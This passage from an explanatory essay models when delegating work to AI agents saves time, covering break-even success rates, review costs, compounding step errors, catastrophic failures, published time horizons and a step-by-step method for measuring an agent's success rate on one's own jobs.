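A speed-up below 1 means using the model wastes time. GPT-5 produced its results 90 times faster than the experts, but reviewing and redoing the work reduced the speed-up to 1.12. The break-even win rate is about 28 percent, because reviewing takes a little over a quarter as long as doing the task. At a 50 percent win rate, the speed-up would be 1.28. Even a model that always won would give a speed-up of only about 3.6, unless people reviewed its work faster or less often.

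The column for unlimited tries is less convincing because it is based on the assumption that the model, like the coin-flip agent, has the same chance of success after every failure. Patwardhan and colleagues think their own assumption understates the model's usefulness, since an expert can improve the instructions after seeing a failure and will review the next attempt faster. That is plausible when unclear instructions caused the failure, but less so when the model lacks the ability to do the task.

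Several other assumptions affect the one-try figures. A win means the model beat a professional, and the most common rating for GPT-5's losing work was "acceptable but subpar", so many losses would need little or no repair. The review time comes from graders comparing two or more pieces of work, so checking just one might be faster. But the experts received complete, precise task descriptions, and in most jobs someone has to write those.

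The calculation also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Experts classed roughly 3 percent of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, or about 2 percent of all its work. GPT-5 saved an average of 44 minutes per task. If reviewers missed one in five of the catastrophic results, and each miss did harm equivalent to about 200 hours of work, that saving would disappear. A wrong diagnosis could do that much harm, but an embarrassing slide is unlikely to.

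### Ten steps at 95 percent

Long jobs often consist of steps that depend on one another. If an agent has a 95 percent chance of getting each step right and never repairs an earlier mistake, it completes ten steps correctly about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10). It would need a 99.5 percent chance at each step to complete all ten steps correctly 95 percent of the time. On Ord's half-life curve, dividing a job differently doesn't change its overall chance of success, so a 60-minute task is as likely to succeed as a 20-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks.

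Checking after each step saves time, because a mistake then ruins only that step and not the ones that follow. Suppose the quick-check job consists of ten equal steps. A 50 percent chance of completing the job implies a 93.3 percent chance of completing each step. If the person spreads the same 45 minutes of checking over the ten steps and redoes each failed step by hand, redoing takes about 16 minutes on average instead of two hours. The total falls from 3 hours to under 1.3 hours. Even the slow-check job would take only about 2.5 hours this way, which makes it worth delegating. However, ten interruptions would make it harder for the person to do anything else.

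These figures assume that each mistake is visible as soon as it happens. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by groups of agents, mostly on research questions rather than code. A typical run had gone wrong by the time it was 18 percent complete, but the symptom appeared much later. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model labeled the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

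An early check is therefore especially useful, and it should cover the agent's plan as well as its first results. Returning the agent to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the plan or the rules the agent was following were at fault, so it would have repeated the mistake.

### What a published time horizon adds

A time horizon can supply a first guess at p. Suppose that instructing and checking always take the same share of a job, and that the person catches every failure and redoes it from scratch. The break-even success rate then equals that share. METR's formula, with a typical slope of 0.8, converts it into the longest job worth delegating:

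| Share of the job spent instructing and checking | Success rate needed | Longest job worth delegating |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 5.7 times the 50 percent horizon |
| 25% | 25% | 3.9 times the horizon |
| 50% | 50% | The horizon itself |
| 80% | 80% | 0.18 times the horizon |

Under these assumptions, the longest job worth delegating is at the 50 percent horizon if instructing and checking take half the job's length. That limit is much longer for people who can check quickly and shorter for those who check slowly.

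But the guess may be far too optimistic for real work. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a work week implies an 86 percent success rate on a four-hour job, but OpenAI's October figures for jobs its researchers delegated suggest a rate of about 40 percent without help.

| Job | Average total at 86 percent | Average total at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Slow check | 2.8 hours | 4.65 hours |
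| Leaky check | 2 hours | 5.3 hours |

The quick-check job is worth delegating at either rate, so its owner doesn't need a better estimate. Whether the other two jobs are worth delegating depends on which rate applies. H may also be several times shorter than the newcomer's time that METR uses for its horizon.

Published figures are more useful for deciding which agents to try and when to repeat a test with a new model. *AI Evals*, a guide to testing AI products, warns that a high score on a benchmark such as Terminal-Bench is weak evidence of how well a model will work in a company's own systems, which the benchmark does not include. The success rate also depends on who is delegating. Anthropic found that Claude Code sessions succeeded more often when the user knew more about the subject, though experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge.

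### Measuring it on one's own jobs

No benchmark can supply s, v, R or L, and people can measure most of them in the course of ordinary work:

1. Choose one kind of job, such as small bug fixes in a particular project. For each new job, write down how long it would take by hand and what an acceptable result must do.
2. Delegate the next 20 or so as they arrive, without skipping those that look hard. Use the same agent and settings throughout.
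3. Record the minutes spent instructing, checking and repairing, including time spent on attempts that came to nothing. Note the running cost.
4. Do a few more jobs by hand, chosen by coin flip, to test the time estimates, because people can misjudge whether AI is saving them time, as in METR's 2025 trial.
5. Ask a colleague to recheck the accepted results, or return to them after a month, and count the failures that got through.
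6. Put the averages into the formula, and repeat the test when the agent or the work changes substantially.

The recheck matters because missed failures get counted as successes. Suppose a person accepts 12 of 20 results, and a colleague later finds that two of the 12 are wrong. The success rate is 50 percent, not 60, and the first check caught eight of the ten failures.

If an agent succeeds at 10 of 20 jobs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 30 to 70 percent. That whole range is above the quick-check job's break-even rate of 25 percent, so that job is worth delegating. The range includes the slow-check job's break-even rate of 56 percent, so 20 jobs are too few to decide whether to delegate that one. But telling 50 from 56 percent would take about 250 jobs, and the wrong choice wastes only 15 minutes each time.

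Twenty jobs give only a rough idea of d. A team can get more evidence from its own past bugs, using the method that Yang and colleagues recommend for testing AI reviewers. The team finds bugs that have since been fixed, traces each to the change that introduced it, and restores the project to that point with all later history removed. The reviewer then examines the change without being told that it contains a bug. The same test works for human reviewers who don't remember the original change.

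Rare failures that cause large losses are the hardest to measure. If a colleague rechecks 20 accepted results and finds nothing wrong, the true share of bad results could still be as high as 14 percent. If each bad result loses 20 hours, the average loss could be up to 2.8 hours per accepted job, which is more than the time saved in any of the three examples. For such jobs, it may be easier to reduce the loss (L) than to measure the share of bad results (d), for example by releasing a change to a few users first and keeping it easy to undo.
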